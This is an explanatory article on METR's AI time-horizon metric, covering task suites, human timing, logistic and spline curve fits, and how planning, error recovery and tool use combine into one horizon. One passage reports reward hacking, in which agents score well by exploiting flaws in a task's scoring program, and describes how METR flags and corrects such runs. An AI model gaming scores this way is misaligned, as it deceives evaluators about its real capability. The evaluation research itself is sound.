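# What a single time horizon says about an AI model's planning, error recovery and tool use

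## What is a time horizon, and what are planning, error recovery and tool use?

A time horizon measures how hard a task an AI model can complete, with difficulty expressed as the working time a skilled person needs for the same task. The usual version is the 50% time horizon, which is the task length, in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours. It succeeds more often on shorter tasks and less often on longer ones.

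Suppose a restaurant times its head chef on every dish and then has a trainee attempt each dish several times. The trainee always gets the five-minute omelette right, gets the two-hour pie right on about half the attempts, and nearly always ruins the dish that takes the chef a whole day. The trainee's 50% time horizon is two hours. The trainee's own speed doesn't affect the horizon, so a correct pie counts the same whether it takes the trainee forty minutes or all afternoon.

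METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, introduced the measure in March 2025. According to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, its staff left another AI safety nonprofit in 2023 to provide independent evaluations of leading models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) describes two problems with existing benchmarks (fixed sets of test problems): models reached the ceiling of each one faster and faster, and there was no common scale for comparing results across benchmarks. Nobody could quantify how much more capable Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from 2025, was than GPT-2, from 2019. The time people take to complete a task offered a common scale. Kwa and colleagues credit Ngo with proposing its use earlier.

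A second reason METR chose task length is that it expected long tasks to demand something that short ones do not. In the podcast interview AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, Rein, who co-wrote the paper, described being puzzled that models could solve olympiad mathematics but failed at errands slightly harder than booking a flight. He and his colleagues wanted to factor out expertise and measure something closer to the number of actions a task requires, though he called that idea "mushy" and did not want to over-claim. METR's announcement, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), similarly said that agents seemed to have more trouble stringing actions together than carrying out any single step.

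On the original tasks, GPT-2 had a time horizon of two seconds, and OpenAI's o3, the best model in the paper, had one of about 110 minutes. The newest measurements are in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update that METR published on 20 November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, puts the time horizon of recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about one human work week, doubling every 3.6 months. The one-week figure has passed through two news outlets, and time horizons have wide error ranges, so it is only an order-of-magnitude estimate.

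### Agent, harness and task suite

A bare language model takes in text and produces text. To do an hour of programming, it also has to run commands, read the results and continue from there. From here on, "agent" means a language model run in a loop where it can use tools and see the results. The harness is the software around the model that supplies its tools, memory and instructions. METR usually calls it a scaffold.

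Lassiter and Bent (2026) found no standard definition of "agent" in their survey of the field, *Defining AI Agents*. They point out that OpenAI defines an agent by its independence from the user, while Anthropic defines it by the model directing its own process and choice of tools.

A time horizon measures a model and its harness together. METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, explains that staff first try the model on a small development set of tasks and choose a suitable harness, which may be a commercial product such as Claude Code or Codex. They then run the model six times on each task in a larger set. Gary Marcus writes in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that much of the recent progress probably comes from code interpreters, verification and harnesses, and less from larger models. Whether or not he is right about the proportions, a better harness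 can lengthen a time horizon without any change to the model.

The task suite is the fixed set of tasks from which METR computes the figure. The 2025 suite had 170 tasks, most of them in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The easiest, such as picking out the shell script from four files, take a person a few seconds. One of the hardest, making a trading simulation run thirty times faster, takes eight hours. A program scores each attempt. To measure how long the tasks take people, METR mostly relied on paid professionals with about five years' experience on average. They generally got the same instructions as the agents and, like the agents, had no prior familiarity with the task.

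### What the figure does not mean

A two-hour time horizon refers to tasks that take people about two hours. The most common misreading, which METR explicitly rejects, is that an agent can work unattended for that long. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, because they often write code in one go, look fewer things up and type faster. Running an agent all night doesn't show that it has an eight-hour horizon. Nor does having it solve a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems, which are still one-hour tasks because anyone could split them among a thousand workers. METR's idea of a long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier repairs.

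The 50% is also an average across tasks, which people can misread as the chance of success on every task of that length. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and succeeded on some runs and failed on others for the rest. Something other than length must explain the difference, and the skills the tasks require are one obvious candidate.

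A model with a given horizon also can't necessarily be trusted with all work below that length. In a later METR post on misreadings of the measure, one of the paper's main authors notes that some work is worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more. The horizon shrinks sharply well before that level. In the 2025 paper, it was four to six times shorter at 80% success than at 50%. The same author warns against treating the numbers as precise. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours.

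The figure also holds only for tasks like those in the suite. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 agents succeeded on 46% of the company's own research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Those tasks are far shorter than a work week. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, takes such data as proof that METR's chart measures benchmark performance and badly overstates what agents do in practice. The comparison is rougher than he allows, since OpenAI's tasks, time estimates and standard of success all differ from METR's. But METR's staff would not dispute the general point, because they say that their tasks are cleaner than most paid work and that their human times are closer to those of a new hire or freelancer than to those of someone who already knows the project.

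### One short task from start to finish

One task in METR's suite, which takes a person 56 minutes, is to write a short Python program that converts data files from one layout to another. The instructions don't include the conversion rules, so the agent has to infer them from example files that show the data before and after. The run that follows is invented, but each of its steps is ordinary.

The agent lists the contents of the folder, then prints one pair of example files. This is tool use, which means choosing the right tool, calling it correctly and reading its output correctly. A wrong file name would produce an error message, and misreading the output would lead the agent to a wrong rule.

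Next the agent lists its steps in order. It will compare the examples, note the rules, write the program, test it on the examples and only then convert the remaining file. This is planning, which means choosing and ordering the steps toward a goal, and revising them when needed.

The agent writes the program and runs it without getting an error message. It then compares the output with the examples, as planned, and finds that most of the dates are wrong. It had worked out the date rule from a record dated 05/05/2021, which doesn't show whether the day or the month comes first, and had guessed the month. It looks at two of the mismatched records, swaps day and month in the program, and repeats the comparison, and this time everything matches. This is error recovery, which means noticing during a task that something has gone wrong and correcting it. The agent converts the last file and submits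 it, the scoring program finds the expected result, and METR records one pass.

The three skills overlap most in the comparison step. The agent made the comparison because its plan included one, needed a correct command to carry it out, and found the error only through it. The program never crashed, so without that step in the plan, the agent would have had no sign of an error to recover from. Error recovery also overlaps with planning because it often consists only of revising the plan after a setback. Tool use overlaps with planning as well. Lassiter and Bent describe an index of tool use that deducts half a point whenever an agent ignores a better tool than the one it picked, and picking the better tool usually depends on what the agent means to do next.

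Suppose instead that the agent submits the file with the wrong dates. It may never have planned a test, it may have run the test and misread the result, or it may have seen the mismatch and kept rerunning the same faulty program until it hit its limit. The scoring program records a fail in each case, though someone reading the transcript could more or less tell which had happened.

### Three meanings of "separable"

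Whether planning, error recovery and tool use are separable skills depends on what "separable" means, and people use the word to make three different claims.

Skills are *separable in concept* if one can describe an agent that has one and lacks the other. Planning, error recovery and tool use meet this standard even though they overlap. For example, one can imagine an agent that makes excellent plans but gets every command wrong. Researchers already sort their tests in a similar way. Lassiter and Bent cite a 2025 survey by Zhu and colleagues that lists planning, self-reflection and interaction under different headings. But skills are easy to separate in concept, and a list of headings is not evidence about how actual agents behave.

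Skills are *separable in scores* if test results distinguish them across many test-takers. Suppose fifty models take a test of planning and a test of tool use. If both tests put the models in the same order with the same gaps, the second test adds no information, however differently the two skills are defined. If some models do well on one test and badly on the other, the skills are separable and each score is worth reporting. The result can depend on which models are tested, because scores on two skills may rise together in one group of models but not in another.

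Two skills are *separable by intervention* if an intervention can change one while the other stays the same. The intervention might be a new harness or another round of training for a model, or practice or a brain injury for a person.

Knowing how the scores for two abilities are related doesn't tell us whether an intervention would change both abilities. For example, across a thousand adults, the left and right legs are so nearly equal in length that measuring one is enough, but a badly set fracture can still shorten one leg and leave the other alone. Conversely, two models might differ plainly in their scores for planning and tool use even though every known training method that improves one ability also improves the other. Someone choosing between two models today needs to know about scores, but predicting what a better harness would do to the time horizon requires knowing about interventions.

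### What METR credits for the growth

In the abstract of its 2025 paper, METR writes that the increase in time horizons seems to come mainly from greater reliability, ability to adapt to mistakes, logical reasoning and capacity for tool use. Adapting to mistakes is error recovery, but the list doesn't include planning. Reliability differs from the other skills listed because an improvement in any of them could make an agent more reliable.

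The evidence comes from transcripts of a random sample of failed runs, which Kwa and colleagues sorted by type of failure. The sample included 31 runs by a version of GPT-4 and 32 by the later o1, both OpenAI models.

| Type of failure | GPT-4 | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Poor planning or tool choice | 4 | 6 |
| Incorrect mental arithmetic or reasoning | 6 | 7 |
| Giving up too early | 8 | 16 |
| Repeating failed actions | 12 | 2 |
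| Other | 1 | 1 |

Repeated failed actions fell from 12 to 2, which is the most striking change and supports the claim about adapting to mistakes. But cases of giving up too early doubled, and an agent that gives up after an error has not recovered from it either. Together, the two categories fell only from 20 of 31 failures to 18 of 32, though these totals probably overstate failures of recovery because some agents may have given up for reasons unrelated to an error. How much error recovery improved between these two models therefore depends a good deal on whether giving up counts as a failure to recover.

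The counts provide little information about planning and tool use. The two share a row, and the count in that row rose slightly. This does not show that either skill got worse, because o1 completed more of the tasks and its failures came from harder ones, and because a sample of failures leaves out all the runs in which a skill worked. The paper's claim that tool use improved greatly rests on observations from reading the transcripts. The claim may well be right, but 63 failed runs by two models are weak evidence for what caused six years of growth.

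METR calculates the time horizon from how long each task takes a human and whether each model run passed or failed, and uses none of this reading. A model that has stopped repeating failed commands gets the same credit for the same passes as one that has learned to plan a test before submitting.

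## How are many task results turned into one number?

METR starts with a table in which each row is a task, listed with the time it takes a human, and each column is a model. Each cell records that model's passes and fails on that task. The table has 228 rows for Time Horizon 1.1, the version of the task suite that METR introduced in January 2026. METR then reduces each column to a single length of time.

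### Scoring the tasks

A task consists of written instructions, some starter files and a program that scores the result. Many of these programs return only a pass or a fail. Others return a number, such as how fast the finished code runs, and METR turns that number into a pass or a fail by setting a threshold at human level. For HCAST, a collection that supplies 157 of the tasks, the threshold is the target score that METR also gave to the people it timed. For RE-Bench, which supplies five research-engineering tasks rated at eight hours each, it is the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours. The other 66 tasks are one-step questions that take people a few seconds, such as which of four files most likely contains a password, and each answer is either right or wrong.

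An agent that narrowly misses a task's pass threshold gets the same failing score as one that produces nothing. Kwa and colleagues also tried keeping the partial scores, and the time horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet rose from just under an hour to nearly two hours. They thought the longer horizon overstated what recent models can do, because it is easier to average half marks than to match human performance half the time.

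### Timing people

METR pays people to attempt the tasks under timed conditions, with bonuses for succeeding and for being faster than others. A task typically gets about four attempts. METR discards the failures and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which is the *n*th root of the product of *n* times. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. The geometric mean suits these data because people's times differ by multiples, so one very slow attempt would dominate an ordinary average. METR (2026) estimates that ordinary averages would be about 25% higher.

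Discarding the failures is harder to justify. Kwa and colleagues did it partly because many people failed for reasons that had little to do with a task's difficulty. Some lacked the right expertise, and the pay scheme encouraged people to give up early and move to tasks where they expected to earn more. But if someone gives up after six hours, that is still some evidence that the task takes more than six hours. The recorded times are therefore probably too short for the longer tasks, where often fewer than half of the attempts succeed. When METR applied its calculation for models to its human participants, their time horizon was only about an hour and a half, although METR paid them for up to eight hours per task. METR considers that figure artificially low for the same reasons.

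For some tasks, nobody produced a usable time, so METR uses an expert's estimate. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, by Nguyen and Fithian (2026), two statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, reports that this is true of 29% of the 228 tasks. Human times are most often missing for the longest tasks, which matter most for current models. According to METR, only five of the 31 tasks rated at eight hours or more have times from actual human attempts.

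Both kinds of figure are noisy. In a note on its modelling choices, METR (2026) calculates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates fall within a factor of four. This noise lengthens the strongest models' horizons, because some of the tasks listed as longest are there only because their lengths were overestimated, and a model that passes them is credited with completing longer tasks than it did. METR's rough correction would shorten the best models' horizons by about 30%, though METR can't rule out any reduction from 0% to 60%. Discarding failures biases horizons in the opposite direction, and the net effect is unclear.

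### Running the agents and weighting the tasks

The same agent can pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next, so METR repeats each task, about eight times in the original paper and six times now. Before counting the passes, METR staff look for reward hacking, in which an agent gets a good score by exploiting a flaw in the task or its scoring program instead of doing the work. Software flags suspicious runs, and several people review them and correct the scores. METR then calculates the share of runs that the agent passed for each task.

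Some of the 228 tasks are closely related, such as a group that asks for crosswords of different sizes. An agent that is good at crosswords would pass most of that group, so counting every puzzle in full would give that one skill too much influence. METR therefore sorts the tasks into 79 families and weights each task by 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of tasks in its family. In a family of 16, each task counts for a quarter, so the whole family counts as much as four independent tasks. The kind of task matters only at this step of the calculation, and it affects only how much a result counts.

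### Fitting the curve

METR now has a human time and a success rate for every task, and it fits a curve through them. The curve has this formula:

logit *p* = *b* (log₂ *H* − log₂ *t*)

Here *t* is the task's human time, *p* is the agent's probability of passing, *H* is its 50% time horizon, and *b* determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The base-2 logarithm counts doublings. For example, log₂ 240 − log₂ 60 = 2, because 60 minutes doubled twice is 240 minutes. The logit of *p* is the natural logarithm of the odds, *p*/(1 − *p*). The formula uses it because a probability must stay between 0 and 1, while the number of doublings between a task and the horizon has no limits.

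For an agent with *H* = 240 minutes and *b* = 0.6, a 60-minute task is two doublings below the horizon, so the logit is 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. The odds of success are e^1.2, or about 3.3 to 1, which is a probability of about 77%.

| Human time | Doublings below the horizon | Logit | Probability of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 4 | 2.4 | 92% |
| 1 hour | 2 | 1.2 | 77% |
| 2 hours | 1 | 0.6 | 65% |
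| 4 hours | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 8 hours | −1 | −0.6 | 35% |
| 16 hours | −2 | −1.2 | 23% |

When *t* equals *H*, the right-hand side is zero and the odds are even, so *H* is the 50% time horizon. The same curve gives the 80% horizon, where the odds of success are 4 to 1. The natural logarithm of 4 is about 1.39, and dividing that by the slope of 0.6 gives 2.31 doublings below 240 minutes, or about 48 minutes. An agent with the same *H* but a slope of 1.2 would have an 80% horizon of about 108 minutes. It would succeed more often than the first agent on tasks shorter than *H* and less often on longer ones.

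*H* and *b* are unknown, so a computer searches for the pair that makes the agent's actual passes and fails most probable, given the weights. It fits each model separately, so adding a new model to the chart doesn't change the others' horizons.

A curve with two adjustable numbers can't follow every bend in the data, so better results can produce a shorter horizon. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, but when METR changed its results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, the horizon fell to 9 hours. A steep curve gives the model almost no chance of failing a trivial task, so a few real failures on such tasks force the fit towards a shallow curve, which drops to 50% at a longer task length. Without those failures, the curve steepened and crossed 50% at a shorter task length, while the 80% horizon almost doubled to more than two hours. An agent whose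 only improvement was to stop making careless mistakes with its tools could therefore end up with a shorter 50% horizon.

Fitting other reasonable curves lowers the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35%. In early 2026, METR found that it had mistakenly left a term in the fit that favoured shallow curves. Removing it lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

### The margin of error

METR calculates its confidence intervals with a bootstrap, a method that measures how much a result would change if the data had come out a little differently. METR draws a new set of task families at random from the existing ones, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It then does the same with the tasks in each family and the runs of each task, and fits the curve again. In the 2025 paper, METR did this 10,000 times. The confidence interval covers the middle 95% of the resulting horizons.

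For Claude Opus 4.6, the interval runs from 5 to 66 hours. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) explains that METR needs both tasks that a model can solve and harder ones that it can't to bracket its ability. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, which left few tasks hard enough to set the upper limit. Adding long tasks helps narrow the interval. When METR raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, the upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimate.

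The confidence interval covers random variation in which tasks are in the suite and how the runs went. It doesn't cover noise in the human completion times or the choice of fitted curve. Comparisons between models are more reliable than the interval's width implies, because all models attempt the same tasks. An unusually easy set of tasks lengthens every model's horizon, so METR is more confident in the growth from model to model than in any single value.

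### Where the skills drop out

This calculation represents the data-conversion task described earlier, in which the agent confused days with months, by its length (56 minutes), its weight and its number of passes. It would treat another 56-minute task with the same weight in the same way, even if that task needed no planning but several unfamiliar tools.

A single time horizon can hide differences in what agents do well. Suppose a suite includes twenty two-hour tasks of equal weight, ten that are hard to plan and ten that need awkward tools. One agent passes all the planning-heavy tasks and none of the tool-heavy ones, and another does the reverse. If their results match on everything else, they get the same time horizon, because each passed half of the two-hour tasks and the formula doesn't account for which half.

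The fit gives each model two numbers, *H* and *b*. The slope, *b*, describes only how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and it seems to carry little reliable information about individual models. METR tested various curves by leaving out one task family at a time and predicting its results from the rest. A version in which all models share one slope predicted best, and in that version only *H* differs between models.

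METR borrowed the general approach from item response theory, a set of statistical methods widely used in educational testing. These methods usually estimate test-takers' ability and questions' difficulty together from passes and fails, so a question counts as hard if able students get it wrong. METR instead fixes each task's difficulty in advance as the logarithm of the time it takes people. If a task takes people ten minutes and every model fails it, METR still treats it as a ten-minute task, while an ordinary item response model would rate it as very hard. Estimating difficulty from the models' results would capture how hard the task is for them, but it would still give each task a single difficulty, which wouldn't show which skill made the task hard.

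### The same data with a more flexible fit

In October 2026, Nguyen and Fithian applied item response theory to METR's results for 26 AI models on the 228 tasks to test whether difficulty for models rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time, as METR's formula assumes. Their baseline was the version with a shared slope, which they also found predicts better than METR's standard version.

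Their spline model replaces log₂ *t* with a flexible curve *f*:

logit *p* = *a* − *b f*(log₂ *t*)

Here *a* is the model's ability. The slope *b* and the curve *f*, which converts human time into difficulty for AI, are the same for all models. The curve is a spline, a smooth line made of joined pieces, which can flatten or steepen but can't go down as human time goes up. A second version uses full item response theory and also gives each task its own difficulty, which can be higher or lower than expected from its human time. This version allows for similarities between tasks in the same family and for repeated runs tending to give the same result.

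To compare the versions, Nguyen and Fithian divided the task families into five groups, fitted each version on four groups and predicted the fifth. Both of their versions were more accurate than the shared-slope version on all twelve measures they used. Most of the improvement was for AI models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, roughly those of the GPT-4 era. For the strongest AI models, the three versions gave nearly the same curve, so the new method barely changes the latest horizons in METR's data.

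Its main finding is that *f* is close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat from 2 to 30 minutes. A task that takes people 30 minutes is barely harder for a model than one that takes them 2 minutes. Raising a model's horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and cover the same distance on METR's chart.

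Overhead may explain part of the flat stretch. Kwa and colleagues at METR watched recordings of 50 human attempts and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three quarters of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit. If much of the recorded time is overhead, a task that takes longer isn't necessarily harder. This is only a guess, and it doesn't obviously explain why the flat stretch extends to 30 minutes.

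Nguyen and Fithian warn that longer tasks could produce new flat or steep stretches, which a straight-line fit would not reveal. This warning has become more pressing because the November update by Kinniment and colleagues includes tasks estimated to take humans far longer than those in the original suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

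The item response version gives each model an ability score that has no unit. Nguyen and Fithian stretched and shifted these scores to match the logarithms of METR's horizons as closely as possible, and the match was almost perfect, with an R² of 0.996, where 1 would mean identical values. This match was visibly closer than the one between METR's horizons and those they had calculated with their own curve. They attribute this to the ability score depending on a model's results on every task, so that a flat stretch in one part of the curve hardly changes it. METR's straight-line method therefore still ranks and spaces the models by overall ability on the suite, but if the true relation between time and difficulty bends, the minutes it assigns to that ability are partly wrong.

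Some of this agreement is expected, because horizons that range from minutes to many hours will correlate strongly with any sensible measure of overall success on the same tasks. A LessWrong post, *How to game the METR plot*, suggested in December 2025 that the horizon might add little to plain benchmark accuracy. Nguyen and Fithian's result supports that suggestion for comparing models. It doesn't show that models have only one ability, because their method, like METR's, describes each model with a single ability score. One of their conditions for a valid horizon is that a single ability for each model and a single difficulty for each task describe the results well, but they assume this without testing it.

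### Do equal multiples mean equal gains?

METR's best-known chart shows horizons on an axis where each doubling takes up the same space, and models' horizons have risen in a roughly straight line. Many readers conclude that AI capability is growing exponentially. The flat stretch shows that equal multiples can differ in difficulty even within METR's own suite. Critics of the chart object more generally that calling growth in capability exponential, or even saying that it has sped up, requires a scale on which equal steps are equal amounts of capability, and that a ranking of models from worst to best doesn't provide one.

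Doublings of the time horizon seem a more reasonable measure of capability than minutes. METR put Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes in January 2026 and Opus 4.6 at 719 minutes in March. If capability were proportional to minutes, the step between these two versions of one product would be larger than all the progress in AI up to Opus 4.5. Counted in doublings, the step is a little over one of the about fourteen since GPT-2, which had a horizon of two seconds. The fit also uses doublings, since *H* appears in the formula only as a logarithm. Measured this way, capability has grown at a fairly steady pace, and the exponential curve appears only when METR converts the result back into hours.

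Human time may exaggerate differences in ability. When Kwa and colleagues gave contractors a few real issues from METR's own code, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. The maintainers mostly just knew the code better, so few people would call them 18 times as capable. If a modest advantage in knowledge or skill can cut a person's time to a tenth, a tenfold longer horizon may likewise reflect a modest advance in a model. This makes doublings a more plausible unit of ability than minutes, but doesn't show that they are the right one. Passes and fails can show that one model is better than another, but the measured size of the gap always depends partly on the choice of fitted curve.

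The argument for a scale in human time is that its units have meaning outside the test. Someone who pays for work pays for twice as much time on a four-hour task as on a two-hour one, whether or not the longer task takes twice the capability. By contrast, the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score from the research group Epoch AI that combines many benchmarks, has units that mean nothing on their own. Nguyen and Fithian compare METR's idea to the Lexile system, which ties reading ability to a measure that people can interpret. One of METR's authors, replying to *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, said the team needed an interpretable metric and accepted that it used data inefficiently.

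The human-time scale therefore describes tasks better than it measures ability. Saying that a model is twice as capable as last year's, or that its planning or error recovery has doubled, requires a theory of capability that isn't needed to report that it passes half of the four-hour tasks and last year's passed half of the two-hour tasks. METR notes that doubling the horizon also doesn't double the share of work that an AI can take over, because an agent that needs help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways, each of which takes a person longer to sort out.

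## How do several skills combine into one pass or fail?

A task may require every skill, so that the weakest one limits the agent, or it may let a strong skill make up for a weak one. Most real tasks do some of both. As a result, two agents with the same time horizon can have very different skills, and the difference may not show until the tasks change.

### Skills that add up and skills that multiply

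Item response theory has a formula for each case. *Misspecifying non-compensatory as compensatory IRT* (2025), a paper on estimating learners' skills, contrasts them. In a compensatory formula, the chance of solving a problem is high when either skill is high. In a non-compensatory one, it is high only when both are. For an agent with two skills, planning and tool use, simple versions look like this:

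skills add up: logit *p* = *θ*₁ + *θ*₂ − *d*

skills multiply: *p* = σ(*θ*₁ − *b*₁) × σ(*θ*₂ − *b*₂)

Here *θ*₁ and *θ*₂ are the agent's levels of planning and tool use. The task has an overall difficulty *d* in the first formula and a separate difficulty for each skill, *b*₁ and *b*₂, in the second. The function σ turns a logit into a probability, so σ(0) is 50%. The table compares two invented agents on a task with *d* = 2 and *b*₁ = *b*₂ = 0.

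| Agent | Planning | Tool use | Success if skills add up | Success if skills multiply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 3 | −1 | 50% | 26% |
| All-rounder | 1 | 1 | 50% | 53% |

Adding the skills makes the two agents equal, because both total 2. Under multiplication, the specialist needs to get both the planning and the tools right, and it gets the planning right 95% of the time but the tools only 27% of the time.

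Some evidence suggests that multiplication describes language models better. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared such formulas on eleven models' answers to 1,040 planning questions of eight kinds. A formula that multiplies two skills predicted held-out answers better than one with a single ability, while a formula that adds two skills hardly improved on the single ability. But the paper's additive formula, like the one above, gives both skills the same weight on every question, so the sum behaves as a single ability and could hardly have predicted better than one. The usual compensatory formula, which the paper left out for simplicity, allows the weights to differ between questions. The result is therefore stronger evidence against a single ability than against compensation.

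One task can also mix the two. In the data-conversion task described earlier, no agent passes without correct commands, so tool use multiplies with everything else. But an agent can get the date rule right either by inferring it correctly at the start or by testing its program and correcting a wrong guess. If it infers the rule correctly 60% of the time and corrects 80% of its wrong guesses, it ends up with the right rule 92% of the time. An agent that infers the rule correctly 92% of the time and never tests anything does equally well.

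### Two agents with the same horizon

Repeated over many steps, this trade-off lets quite different agents share a time horizon. Suppose a task is a chain of *n* steps. At each step the agent makes an error with probability *e*, and it immediately repairs a share *r* of its errors. Any error it doesn't repair fails the task. The chance of a fatal error at each step is then *e*(1 − *r*), and the agent must avoid one *n* times in a row:

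P(success) = (1 − *e*(1 − *r*))^*n*

Agent A makes an error on 1% of steps (*e*) and repairs 50% of its errors (*r*). Agent B makes an error on 4% of steps but repairs 87.5% of them. Both have a 0.5% chance of a fatal error per step (1% × 50% for A and 4% × 12.5% for B). Each agent's chance of success therefore falls to one half after ln 0.5 / ln 0.995 steps, or about 138. If every step takes a person a minute, both have a time horizon of about 2 hours 18 minutes.

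Now suppose that some steps are irreversible, so that any error there is fatal.

| Irreversible steps | Agent A's 50% horizon | Agent B's 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| None | 138 steps | 138 steps |
| One in ten | 126 steps | 81 steps |
| All | 69 steps | 17 steps |

In software work, an agent can undo most errors by editing the program and running it again. It can't undo emailing the wrong customer or deleting the only copy of a file. B's horizon on software tasks would therefore be a poor guide to its performance on work where errors can't be undone, while A's horizon would be a better guide to A's performance.

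On tasks with no irreversible steps, pass/fail results can't distinguish the two agents. They are equally likely to succeed at every task length, so their success curves have the same slope and their 80% horizons are equal. Someone reading the transcripts would quickly notice the difference, since A makes about one error over 100 steps and B makes about four.

Growth in the horizon is just as ambiguous. A doubles its horizon if it halves its errors, or if it makes as many errors as before but repairs 75% of them. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) derives the horizon for an agent that never corrects itself, which is ln *s* / ln *p* steps for a success rate *s* and a per-step accuracy *p*. The paper shows that once accuracy is high, tiny gains lengthen the horizon greatly. Going from 99% to 99.5% per step doubles it from 69 steps to 138. That gain would look negligible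 on a test of single steps, and the doubled horizon alone would not show whether the agent made fewer errors or repaired more of them.

Planning enters this calculation differently if the agent plans only once, at the start. Let *q* be the probability that the plan is sound, and suppose that an unsound plan always fails. The chance of success becomes *q* × 0.995^*n* for both agents. With *q* = 0.9, the 50% horizon falls only from 138 steps to about 117. The 80% horizon falls by about half, from about 45 steps to about 23, because unsound plans make 10% of attempts fail, which is half of the 20% failure rate allowed at that horizon. If *q* is below 0.5, there is no 50% horizon, since the agent fails more than half of even the shortest tasks, and repairing individual steps better can't help. A real agent may notice that its plan is failing and make a new one, which would raise *q* and turn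 part of planning into error recovery.

All of this assumes that each step carries the same risk of error, whatever happened before. Sinha and colleagues make the same assumption only to get a simple formula, but in their experiments, models made more errors after they had already made some.

### Ord's half-life

Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, applied the same arithmetic to METR's results in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). He proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that a person would need for the task. The success rate then falls exponentially as tasks get longer, and the 50% time horizon is the agent's half-life. An agent with a one-hour horizon would pass half of one-hour tasks, a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks.

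Ord's explanation is that a longer task contains more subtasks and the agent must succeed at all of them. This explains why an agent that can do a day's work can't complete a two-day task by simply doing it twice. If it has a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work and the same chance on Tuesday, it completes both days' work only 25% of the time. The total risk of an hour-long task is the same whether it is divided into sixty one-minute subtasks or six ten-minute ones.

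The account also explains why 50% and 80% horizons have doubled at about the same pace, because halving the failure rate doubles the horizon at every level of success. It uses only one number for each agent, while METR's curve uses two. Ord judged that it fitted METR's data about as well overall, but he hadn't compared the fits formally and presented the idea as only suggestive.

A constant failure rate shows at most that an agent's chance of a fatal error doesn't change as the task goes on. He also took the fit as a sign that agents are not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes, but the rate counts only the errors that an agent fails to repair. Agent B repairs seven of every eight errors and still has a constant rate.

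People did better on long tasks than a half-life would imply. METR's human participants had a horizon of about an hour and a half, so with a constant failure rate they would succeed at about 0.4% of 12-hour tasks, but they succeeded at more than 20%. Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting failed subtasks. He also noted that pooling people of different ability could produce the same pattern, even if each person had a constant failure rate.

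### The gap between the 50% and 80% horizons

A constant failure rate fixes the ratio between any two horizons, so the 80% horizon must be ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or 0.32, times the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model when Ord was writing, the horizons were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which he considered close enough given the noise. But Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon was four to six times the 80% horizon across models, which means ratios of about 0.17 to 0.25. If noise explained the difference, some ratios should be above 0.32, but these are all below it.

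Claude Opus 4.5 is even further from a constant failure rate. Its 50% horizon on METR's original suite was 4 hours 49 minutes, so a constant rate would give an 80% horizon of about 93 minutes. The actual 80% horizon was 27 minutes, or 0.09 times the 50% horizon. The model did better on long tasks than its many failures on shorter ones would suggest.

The ratio is less informative than two separate measurements, because both horizons come from the same curve, which has only two parameters. METR notes that getting better at very hard tasks can lower a model's 80% horizon. Opus 4.5's ratio may therefore be low partly because of a few passes on the longest tasks.

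Ord withdrew the constant rate in February 2026. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, relied on another analyst's fit of METR's data with the Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying how the risk of failure changes over time:

P(success) = exp(−(*t*/*s*)^*k*)

Here *t* is the task's human time and *s* stretches or shrinks the curve. The shape *k* is 1 if the failure rate is constant, below 1 if it falls as the task goes on, and above 1 if it rises. The estimated *k* was below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, and was about 0.37 for people. Better models had a lower failure rate throughout the task, but *k* changed little.

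Even this curve doesn't fit Opus 4.5. A *k* of 0.6 implies a ratio of about 0.15, but the model's ratio of 0.09 would need a *k* of about 0.48. Ord had expected the model to have a lower, more human *k*, but its estimated *k* was similar to those of other agents. He was "pretty puzzled" and suspected noise.

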